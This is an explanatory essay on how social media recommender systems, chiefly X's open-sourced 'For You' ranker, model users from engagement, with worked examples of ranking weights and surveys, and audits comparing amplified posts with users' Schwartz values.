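# How social media recommender systems model what users value and change what users want

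## Behaviour, preferences and values: the background

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all run one. Unlike a search engine, it doesn't need a query. Social media companies adopted recommender systems fairly late. Until 2016 Twitter mostly showed people a chronological feed, which lists what the accounts they follow have posted or reposted, newest first. TikTok's main feed, by contrast, hardly depends on which accounts a user follows. The practical case for ranking is that users have too many posts to get through. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

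Social media platforms nearly always rank posts by engagement, meaning recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and watch time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether its users are happy and come back, but it cannot measure how a single post affects either. It can measure engagement with every post within seconds. The company therefore uses engagement as a proxy for its own goals, and a person's past behaviour as a proxy for what that person cares about. Whether this leaves people able to form, keep and act on values that differ from the ones a platform promotes is a question for psychologists and philosophers as much as for engineers.

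### One turn of the loop

Ruth, a hypothetical user, opens X one evening. The feed shows her a friend's holiday photos, a recipe, an announcement from a city councillor, and two commentators arguing about immigration. She likes the photos, scrolls past the recipe, spends three minutes on the argument and types an annoyed reply.

The platform logs all of this. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. The log doesn't include Ruth's reason for replying. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, points out in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both reactions as a sign that people want more such posts.

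Next, the platform updates its user model, the stored and computed representation of Ruth from which it predicts what she will do. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, a neural network turns her history of likes, replies and shares into an embedding, a list of numbers that places her in a space where nearness to a post predicts engagement with it. Her history now contains a reply to a quarrel, so her position shifts. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-written feature and most of the rules of thumb from this process, so it relies almost entirely on the record of her behaviour.

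To choose the next posts, the system gathers candidates from the accounts Ruth follows and from the rest of the platform. It predicts how likely she is to take each of fifteen actions on each candidate, then combines those predictions into a ranking score. Blocking, muting and reporting count against a post, so the score partly accounts for dislike, but Ruth did none of these. The following evening she finds more quarrels, some of them between strangers, and the system logs her reactions to these too. This cycle, in which a feed is trained on behaviour it has helped to shape, is called a feedback loop.

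Ruth can only react to posts that the system shows her, so the evidence about her is partly a product of its earlier choices. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, so engineers have to work out how much of a click reflects the post and how much its position. The user model's predictions are good in aggregate but poor for any one person and post; Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The loop could also fill Ruth's feed with quarrels over several weeks without changing her, so a change in her feed does not prove that she has changed.

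### What Ruth watches and what she cares about

Suppose Ruth watches videos of quarrels every night but says, sincerely, that kindness matters to her more than almost anything. Several different things are true of her, and it helps to have a word for each.

Ruth has an *interest* in political quarrels, meaning that they hold her attention. Her *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers she wants by watching what she does, is for more of them. Her *stated preference*, which is what she says she wants when asked, may well be for fewer. She has *attitudes* towards the councillor and the immigration bill, each a judgement for or against a particular thing. Kindness is a *value*. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) borrows a definition of values as what people "consider important in life". *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*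 (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) adds that values, unlike attitudes, carry over from one situation to the next. If Ruth values kindness, that value affects how she treats her sister, her colleagues and strangers online.

Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences over stated ones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: what people say may not predict what they do, and survey respondents may shade their answers towards what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Platforms also have more data on behaviour. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their system on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. The argument against relying on behaviour is that much of it is quick and automatic,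 and a person who thought about it might disown it. Engagement still dominates ranking, but Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that many companies now also predict users' survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. To illustrate the results, the paper describes a reader who is tempted by a sensational political opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. She is more likely to read a recommended article if it is the opinion piece, and she enjoys it more, but afterwards she feels that her time was less well spent and is less willing to pay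 for the service or return to it. Her behaviour therefore reflects her enjoyment but misses something else she cares about.

However, users' values can't be read directly from their stated preferences about posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention users who want to see misinformation so that they can talk to friends and relatives about it. Those users ask for content they think is bad because they care about the people who believe it. Ruth might have a similar reason for following quarrels, so one would have to ask her about her values separately.

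### Schwartz's circle of values

Words like "kindness" are loose, so comparing a person's values with those in a feed requires a fixed vocabulary for both. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 proposed ten basic values that people in all societies recognise. The current version, set out in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), divides the same range of values into 19. Schwartz defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance from person to person, and serve as guiding principles. He traces them to three things every human group has to manage: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with one another, and surviving as a group.

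| Group | Values in the group | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power over resources, face (public image) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, avoiding upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
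| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

The 19 values are arranged in a circle. Two values sit close together if a single action can easily serve both, and far apart if serving one tends to frustrate the other. Defying an authority, for example, expresses independence and brings some excitement, so independent action and stimulation are neighbours. It also violates conformity, which lies across the circle. Schwartz has compared the circle to the continuum of colours, where boundaries are drawn for convenience. Hedonism, for instance, shares something with both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another is not always the one that conflicts with it most.

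Ruth's kindness is roughly what Schwartz calls caring, although his term covers only people close to her. Her concern for strangers would fall under concern for all people or tolerance. If the quarrels she watches are mostly about who can humiliate whom, they express power and face, which are on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle of values.

To measure a person's value profile, researchers use a questionnaire of 57 short portraits, three for each value. An item from a shorter version reads "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him". Respondents rate how much the person described is like them, usually on a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Because some people rate everything highly, researchers can subtract each respondent's average from their scores, as *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* did with the shorter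 version. Suppose Ruth's average over all 57 items is 4.2. She gives the caring portraits 6, 5 and 6 (mean 5.67) and the stimulation portraits 3, 4 and 3 (mean 3.33), so her centred scores are +1.47 for caring and −0.87 for stimulation. Centred scores give the order of a person's priorities, which is needed to check whether a feed puts the same things first.

Researchers have tested the instrument extensively. Schwartz and colleagues gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries, though they used convenience samples and nearly two-thirds of the respondents were students. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch later analysed answers from 53,472 people. They found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most, but was less reliable for the other two. In *The Theory of Individual Values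 in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered all 19 in a sample of 9,590.

The profile is still a self-report, and respondents may describe the person they would like to be. The portraits reduce this problem a little because respondents don't have to say outright that they value kindness, but they can still easily tell which answers are flattering. The better defence of the profile is that its scores predict behaviour. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite Schwartz's findings that people's general priorities predict how they cooperate and vote.

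### Two meanings of "the platform's values"

"What a platform values" can refer either to the goals built into its ranking score (which actions count, how heavily, and for what business aim) or to the values expressed in the posts it amplifies. Amplifying a kind of post means showing it more often than a comparison feed would, usually a feed built only from followed accounts.

A platform's goals for its ranking system do not determine what the promoted posts will express. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking around what it called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands. According to Narayanan, who draws on leaked company documents, the change had the opposite of its intended effect, and posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach.

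Researchers also cannot tell from the engagement score alone which values it favours. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that a "value-free" engagement goal does not produce neutral results, because it favours short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the posts X amplified in the autumn of 2024 and found a more mixed pattern. Openness to change became more prominent, but conservation values gained more, led by conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. The plainly individualistic self-enhancement values became less prominent. The feed was not neutral, which fits the general argument, but the claim about which values engagement favours was only partly right.

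None of this requires anyone at the company to want users to become more traditional or to change in any other way. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus. Few people click on any advertisement, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on a disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the software counts it as a success and shows it again. The click figures don't record how many viewers were repelled. A political or moral slant can arise in the same way. Companies do deliberately design their apps so that people act on impulse, but their aim is to hold attention, which is compatible with almost any set of values in the posts.

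### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of social media often combine the claims that feeds model people inaccurately, change them and take away their freedom. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

To test whether a recommender system misjudges what a user wants, researchers need to measure, at roughly the same time, what the system selects for that person and what the person says they want or value. They also need a comparison feed, since a feed full of anger may only show that the user follows angry people. Milli and colleagues point out that even a comparison with the chronological feed is not enough, because a user might prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. They therefore asked 806 Twitter users, post by post, whether they wanted to see more like it. Such evidence can show that the system's selections differ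 from what users say they want, but not which of the two better reflects what they really want. Someone who trusts behaviour over words will say that the survey answers are wrong.

**The feed changes the user.** Measuring users once, however thoroughly, can't show whether this has happened, because people who already like quarrels are shown more of them, so their tastes and feeds will match whichever came first. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through outside links and their own subscriptions, though many commentators had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations. The best evidence comes from randomly assigning people to different feeds and then measuring what they want or believe by some means other than their clicks, because clicks depend on what the feed shows. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm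 moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports such an experiment, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users of X. After seven weeks, people moved from a chronological to an algorithmic feed had shifted towards more conservative positions on matters such as the war in Ukraine. Those are mostly attitudes in the sense given above, and a person can change their mind about a war without changing their values. A study has to measure values directly to show that a feed has altered them.

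**The change damages autonomy.** Experiments alone cannot settle this claim. Friends, teachers and novels also change what people care about, mostly without objection, so the claim needs an account of what makes some influences objectionable. Philosophers have offered several, based on a person's ability to form, examine and live by their own aims. Researchers need such an account to know which facts to collect, such as whether Ruth knew what the feed was doing, whether she could have stopped it, and whether she would endorse the result on reflection. Asking users whether they feel in control is not a reliable substitute. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. Autonomy can also suffer when values have not changed. If the feed leads Ruth to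 spend her evenings on quarrels, it gets in the way of her living by her values, even though she may still value kindness as much as she ever did.

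## Platform code and documents: how behaviour becomes a model of the user

Most of what outsiders know in detail about how a large platform models its users comes from X. On 20 January 2026 the company released code for "For You", its default feed. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised the release ten days earlier and said that new versions would follow every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In May X added a small working copy of the prediction model, and in August it added the weights, which set how much each predicted action counts towards a post's ranking score. With these releases, a reader can trace Ruth's annoyed reply from when she sends it to the next evening's feed.

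The code is for a fairly new system. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter article about the release, describes the old Twitter recommender as a collection of services that different teams built over a decade, with hundreds of hand-written features. The new system relies almost entirely on a single neural network.

### Turning actions into numbers

When Ruth opens the app, X's software first collects data about her, which X lists as her recent actions, the accounts and topics she follows, her IP address, the people who follow her back and the posts it has already shown her. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's reading of the code, also found a guess at the viewer's gender, with a confidence score.

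Ruth's actions matter most. According to *Phoenix*, X's technical notes on the prediction model, the released version reads a history of up to 127 items. Each item contains a post, its author, what Ruth did with the post and where in the app she did it. Her evening with the two commentators becomes an item equivalent to "this post, this author, lingered, replied".

The model can only calculate with numbers, so it represents each post, author and user as a list of numbers called an embedding. To find Ruth's, the software uses two hashing formulas to turn her account ID into two row numbers, then looks up those rows in a table of a million embeddings. X has far more than a million users, so Ruth shares each row with other users, but hardly anyone will share both. Training adjusts the numbers in the table until they help predict what people do.

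Ruth therefore has a standing embedding as well as a recent history. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the August code, concludes that if users change what they react to, the posts that X finds for them should change too, but that their recent actions aren't the only thing that defines them in the system. If Ruth stopped engaging with quarrels, new items would push the old ones out of her history. But her rows in the table would change only as X kept training the model, and nobody outside the company knows how quickly that happens.

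The inputs that the *Phoenix* notes list for the ranking model include a post's ID, author and location in the app, but not its words. A post about the city councillor gets its position from who reacted to it and how. A separate service called Grox reads posts to detect spam, sort them into categories and enforce X's rules. The descriptions of the ranking model and Grox don't mention anything like Schwartz's caring or tradition. If the ranking model captures Ruth's kindness at all, that is because people who value kindness behave alike in some ways on X, and the model can't distinguish that pattern from any other that produces the same clicks.

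### Finding posts near Ruth

X uses Thunder, a store of recent posts, to find candidate posts from accounts Ruth follows. To find candidates from other accounts, Phoenix searches a collection of millions of posts and keeps at most a few thousand.

The search uses two networks, called towers. One turns Ruth's account and history into a single embedding, and the other turns each post into one. The software then takes the dot product of Ruth's embedding with each post's by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. X scales all the embeddings to the same length, so the dot product depends only on their directions. It is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The released model uses 128 numbers per embedding, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose Ruth's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), that of a post containing a quarrel is (0.6,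 0.8) and that of a recipe is (0.8, −0.6). The quarrel scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the recipe scores 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. The quarrel goes through to the next stage, and the recipe probably doesn't.

None of the 128 positions has a label, so an engineer can't look up the seventeenth number to see whether Ruth enjoys political arguments, and Ruth couldn't correct that number if she saw it. A list of topics, such as the ones she has chosen to follow, is cruder, but she can read and change it.

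X supplied a demonstration with the May release. It uses about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window and an example user who has liked and lingered on three posts, one each about American football, basketball and ice hockey. The software finds the 200 nearest posts and ranks them. It can produce a full list from only three posts, as it would for a new user, but the list doesn't prove that the user would want the posts on it.

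This stage limits how a user's values can affect the feed. Suppose Ruth cares about protecting nature but has never reacted to a post about it. The search relies on her history, so it is unlikely to find such posts from accounts she doesn't follow. If she follows a conservation charity, though, its posts go into Thunder and become candidates whether or not they resemble anything she has clicked on. They still have to rank high enough to appear in her feed.

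### Predicting what Ruth will do

X ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Its engineers adapted the model from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. A transformer takes in a sequence of items and lets each draw on information from the others. The items are pieces of words in a chatbot, but here they are Ruth's embedding, her history and a batch of candidate posts (up to 64 in the released version).

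For every candidate, the model estimates the probability of each action. The fifteen actions that X listed in May include liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, lingering and following the author, along with four signs of dislike: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty predictions, including whether Ruth will copy a link and how many seconds she will spend looking. Each predicts something X can log, and the prediction for replies does not distinguish a thank-you from an insult.

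X's engineers prevent the model from using one candidate post to score another, so a post's predictions don't depend on which other posts are in the batch. They did this to keep scores consistent and reusable. If Ruth refreshes her feed within three minutes, X can show her posts from a stored pool of up to 750 that it has already scored.

The drawback of that design is that the ranking model scores every post as if it were the only one Ruth would see. A person's values are largely about how much of each thing they want. Ruth might be glad to see one political argument a day and dislike a feed that contains twenty, but having nineteen other arguments in the same batch doesn't lower the predicted probabilities for the twentieth. X leaves variety to later steps, which use simpler rules.

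### Why the weights matter

The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

This simplified example uses two posts, two actions and invented probabilities. Post A, in which a neighbour thanks the people who helped after a flood, fits Ruth's values. The model predicts a 0.10 chance that she will like it and a 0.01 chance that she will reply. Post B, in which a commentator mocks refugees, conflicts with them. It has a 0.02 chance of a like and, because it makes her angry, a 0.05 chance of a reply.

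If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of *w*, post A scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and post B scores 0.02 + 0.05*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 2. If *w* is lower, Ruth sees the neighbour's post first, and if it is higher, she sees the commentator's first. Her predicted behaviour is the same in both cases, and the predictions might be perfectly accurate, but the order depends on the value of *w* that X chose.

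Twitter published its real weights in 2023, when it released an earlier version of its code. This was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The full list, which the software company PostEverywhere reproduces, gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. A reply that the post's author responded to had a weight of 75, which was 150 times that of a like.

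Dataconomy reported that X left the weights out of the code it released in January 2026, citing "security reasons". The May code still lacked them. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg found more than sixty references to settings such as the weights for likes and reports, all pointing to a file that X hadn't included. On 13 August, X published a file of working values. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* took its figures from that release, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, also reported that copying a link counts forty times as much as liking a post. X has kept adjusting the values since. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, gives several of the values for early December in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

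| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by someone who follows you back | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying a link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, negative feedback generally) | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | – |

With the 2023 weights, post A would score 0.185 and post B 0.685. With the August 2026 weights, A would score 0.10 and B 0.26. The newer weights narrow the gap, but B, the commentator's post, still scores much higher. In this example, B outranks A whenever a reply has more than twice the weight of a like, and under the newer weights it has ten times the weight.

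*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, and don't count what other people have already done. So the claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which spread after the August release, is wrong. The weights also make up for the rarity of some actions, as a comment in the code explains. Suppose people like one post in 50 and reply to one in 500. With weights of 0.5 and 5, likes and replies each contribute 0.01 to an average post's score. So a tenfold weight doesn't show that X values replies ten times as much as likes. But a post that provokes five times the usual number of replies gets as large a bonus as one that attracts five times the usual number of likes, and one way to provoke replies is to make people angry.

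The large negative weights have the opposite effect. Suppose the model predicts a 0.4 per cent chance that Ruth will tap "not interested" on post B and no chance that she will on A. At the August weight of −43.2, that takes 0.17 off B's score and puts it below A. A very small chance of an explicit objection can therefore outweigh a much larger chance of an angry reply. X's formula allows for users who dislike what they engage with, but only if they tend to use the button. Ruth argues and doesn't tap it, so the system has little evidence that she objects.

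Mick reports that X has raised the penalty for "not interested" in several steps since August. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight of a like has also gone up. On these figures, the penalty was about 86 times the weight of a like in August and about 79 times in December.

### After the sum

X adjusts the scores before Ruth sees any posts. Posts from accounts she doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score. If the refugee post (B) came from a stranger and the flood post (A) from a neighbour she follows, B would fall from 0.26 to 0.195 but still rank above A. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third about 44 per cent, down to a minimum of 25 per cent for later posts. This stops one commentator from filling the feed, but it doesn't stop ten commentators from filling it with the same argument. Another step lowers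 the ranking of posts that closely resemble others already chosen. The software that inserts advertisements can also move ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears beside one that would embarrass the advertiser.

The table's higher reply weight for people who follow each other is another such choice. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes it as a bet on conversation, since it boosts a friend's post only if Ruth is likely to reply. Facebook made a similar bet in 2018 with "meaningful social interactions", and posts that provoked outrage gained reach. X's version has the same weakness, because an argument with a cousin raises the predicted probability of a reply just as a friendly chat does.

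X's engineers seem to be aware of the general problem. According to Mick, they have written a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if it drew unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to its likes, a pattern X labels "negativity". The rule is in effect an attempt to distinguish approval from other kinds of attention using only behaviour, but it was switched off in early December. X also now labels posts that fish for replies, and its description of the label says "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline". Mick thinks this second rule is live but couldn't confirm it, because the last switch isn't in the public code. Even if it is live, it may not affect the commentator who mocks refugees, because it is aimed at posts that push people to reply and the commentator may never ask for replies.

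All of these settings are separate from the prediction model. *System overview*, a set of lecture notes on the code, points out that X can favour replies over likes without retraining anything. The model predicts what Ruth will do, and the weights set how much X values each action, so better predictions alone won't bring the feed closer to her values. In October IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately. Ruth reads quarrels to the end, so these models could put more quarrels in her feed.

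### Asking users instead: Meta and TikTok

A platform can also ask people about what it shows them. X's August code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published more about how it uses survey answers.

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which it uses for Facebook Reels, the short videos in the Facebook app. Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks people "To what extent does this video match your interests?" about a video they have just watched. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who is asked and who replies, then converts each answer to a yes or a no.

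Meta collects thousands of survey answers a day, far fewer than the clicks and watch times it records. Its engineers therefore kept the main ranking model and trained a small extra layer on top of it. The main model already predicts whether someone will like, share or finish a video. The new layer takes those predictions, along with some information about the person and the video, and learns which combinations go with a "yes" in the survey. It can then estimate an answer for people Meta has never asked. For example, a viewer who finishes a certain kind of video but never shares it might resemble people who said it didn't interest them.

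Before this, Meta had used rules of thumb to infer interests from behaviour. The survey showed that their precision was only 48.3 per cent, meaning that when they marked a video as a match for someone's interests, the person agreed less than half the time. The new model raised precision to 63.2 per cent. It also raised recall, the share of real matches that the system finds, from 45.4 to 66.1 per cent, and overall accuracy from 59.5 to 71.5 per cent.

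These figures imply that people counted about 39 per cent of the videos as matches, or roughly 393 in a thousand. Of those thousand videos, the old rules would mark 369 as matches, 178 of them correctly, while the new model would mark 411, 260 of them correctly. A rule that never marked any video as a match would have classified about 61 per cent of the videos correctly, slightly more than the old rules did. The old rules did this poorly despite the company having so much behavioural data, which supports the complaint that engagement is a poor guide to what people would say they want. The new model is clearly better, though it is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks.

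Meta then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million people, in which some users got the new system and others kept the old one. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Meta now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted rating and demotes those with a low one. It also uses the predictions to revise each user's interest profile, which helps determine the videos that become candidates for recommendation.

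The survey asks about interests, and Ruth could truthfully give a clip of two politicians shouting at each other a 5, because political quarrels interest her. Meta's idea of interest is broad and includes mood, production style and a person's motivation for watching, but the question gives her no way to say that the clip conflicts with how she thinks people should treat each other. The survey would need a different question to find out about her values. Some newer controls come closer by letting users write in their own words what they want to see.

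Meta also judges the model by retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. It reports that every use of the model in its ranking system improved retention. This measure has some merit because people think a little more about opening an app again than about swiping, but they also return to habits they would like to break. In Meta's test, survey ratings, engagement and retention all improved together, so the results don't show what the company would do if users' answers called for a feed that they opened less often.

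TikTok has used surveys for a narrower purpose. In the company's paper *USM*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that recommenders give more weight to positive reactions because negative ones are scarce, and so may neglect signs that people are having a bad time. They put surveys in the feed, trained a model to predict the answers and passed its predictions to the recommender. They focus on unpleasant experiences, such as seeing inappropriate content. Their method may catch some posts that offend a user's values, but a video can be appropriate and still celebrate wealth and status when the viewer thinks people should care less about them.

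### What published code leaves out

The August release made X's public code 10 to 15 times bigger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves. The code is better evidence of how X builds its user model and what it rewards than any interview or leak. It shows, for example, whether X counts replies more heavily than likes.

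X still hasn't released the most important part, the full model that trains continuously on new behaviour. The model it did release is a smaller version, fixed at one moment. (X's own descriptions of this version conflict. One gives it embeddings of 256 numbers and two layers, the other 128 numbers and four layers.) *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists other gaps, including the instructions that Grox follows when it reads posts, the auction for advertisements and the way X assembles a user's action history. The last gap is important here because the history is most of the information the system has about Ruth.

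Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to invite independent reviewers to check this. In a rough test described in *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, Zhu, a user, compared the miniature model's ranking with a real feed and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.10). This isn't good evidence of deception, because the miniature model, the demonstration weights or the collection of sports posts Zhu used could each have produced the mismatch. It does show that the public code is far from enough to reproduce someone's feed.

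Even with complete disclosure, X's recommender would be harder to understand than it was in 2023, when engineers wrote more of the rules by hand. Dataconomy quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun as saying that decisions are moving into neural networks which the company's own engineers don't fully understand. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Musk no longer needs to have a political slant written into the code. He says a model trained on engagement will learn by itself to favour the populist and right-wing accounts that provoke anger, because anger holds attention. Any such slant would be in the trained model, so the code can't confirm his claim, and the weights X released after he made it in January don't settle the matter either. Researchers have to test it by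 looking at what real users see, as they did in the comparison of X's feed with users' values that Stanford HAI described.

X has a settings page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has put any labels on their account or posts. This is useful to someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts. But the file only covers how X treats people as authors, so Ruth, who mostly reads, would learn nothing from it about what X has concluded she wants.

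Effects are even harder to infer from code. In 2023 Twitter's software boosted the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but the actual gain in reach could be smaller or larger, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's article. A higher score gets a post seen by more people, their reactions change later predictions, and the total effect depends on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment. The multiplier reveals even less about how a post affects the people who read it. Platforms could find out, because they run experiments on millions of users. The results Meta published from its test cover ratings, engagement, retention and rule-breaking content, but not whether people's interests or values changed.

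## Audits and surveys: does the feed match what users say they value?

X's code shows that a post scores higher when the user is likely to reply to it. But to learn which values the high-scoring posts express, and whether the user shares them, researchers have to collect real feeds and ask the people who read them what they care about.

Epstein and colleagues combined a survey with an audit. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the group would resemble the country. Participants answered questions about Schwartz's 19 values and installed a browser extension that copied their For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow. A language model then rated how strongly each post expressed each value.

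To separate X's choices from users' own choices of whom to follow, Epstein and colleagues started with the posts from the accounts each person followed and examined which of those posts X promoted into For You. The drawback is that this method leaves out posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, which For You also shows.

### Comparing two orders of priority

For each participant, the researchers compared the order in which the person ranked the 19 values with the order in which X's selection favoured them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is

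ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the gap between a value's places in the two orders.

Suppose there were only five values. Ruth puts caring first, followed by tolerance, tradition, stimulation and power. X's selection favours tradition most, followed by stimulation, caring, power and tolerance. The differences in rank are 2 for caring, 3 for tolerance, 2 for tradition, 2 for stimulation and 1 for power. Their squares add up to 22, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 22)/120, or −0.10, which means the two rankings are almost unrelated.

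| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | – | – |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts that X promoted, in a second study | – | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought X promoted | – | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
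| Posts they replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their priorities, and Democrats and Republicans do so equally. X's selection from those accounts was almost unrelated to users' priorities, with a small tilt against them. The tilt is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall figure is −0.169 to −0.132).

Conservation values gained most from the ranking, while self-transcendence values, which include Ruth's kindness, lost most. X demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability, concern for all people and the protection of nature, demoting caring the most.

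A feed can still match a user's values when the figure for promotion is negative. Suppose the accounts Ruth follows publish 40 posts that express caring and 10 that express tradition, and For You shows her 12 of the caring posts and 6 of the tradition posts. X has promoted tradition more, showing her 60 per cent of those posts against 30 per cent of the caring ones, but she still sees twice as many posts about caring. Epstein and colleagues measured what X's ranking promotes, which is narrower than the "fundamental value misalignment" described in Stanford HAI's article.

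Some of the researchers wrote in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East) that X promotes posts that contradict users' values to both Democrats and Republicans, but more so to Democrats. The Democratic result held up when the team repeated the study, but the two Republican figures fall on either side of zero, so there may be no such mismatch for Republicans.

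The paper also describes a single amplification coefficient for each value, apparently estimated across all users. If so, the correlations compare each person's values with X's general pattern of amplification rather than with that person's own feed. Democrats could then score lower simply because they care less about tradition and security than Republicans do.

Users in both parties overestimated how well X's selection suited them. If Ruth assumes that her feed roughly reflects what she cares about, she has less reason to change or distrust it.

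### Likes, replies and a possible loop

For 24 hours after copying the feeds, the extension recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted their values. But Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values, and Republicans' replies had little relation to whether a post fitted theirs.

Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions, but Twitter's 2023 weights gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total (27 × 6.8 = 184, against 93). Epstein and colleagues therefore propose that a loop forms, as it did for Ruth. Users argue with posts that offend their values, X's model learns that they reply to such posts, and the ranking promotes more of them, which leads to more arguments.

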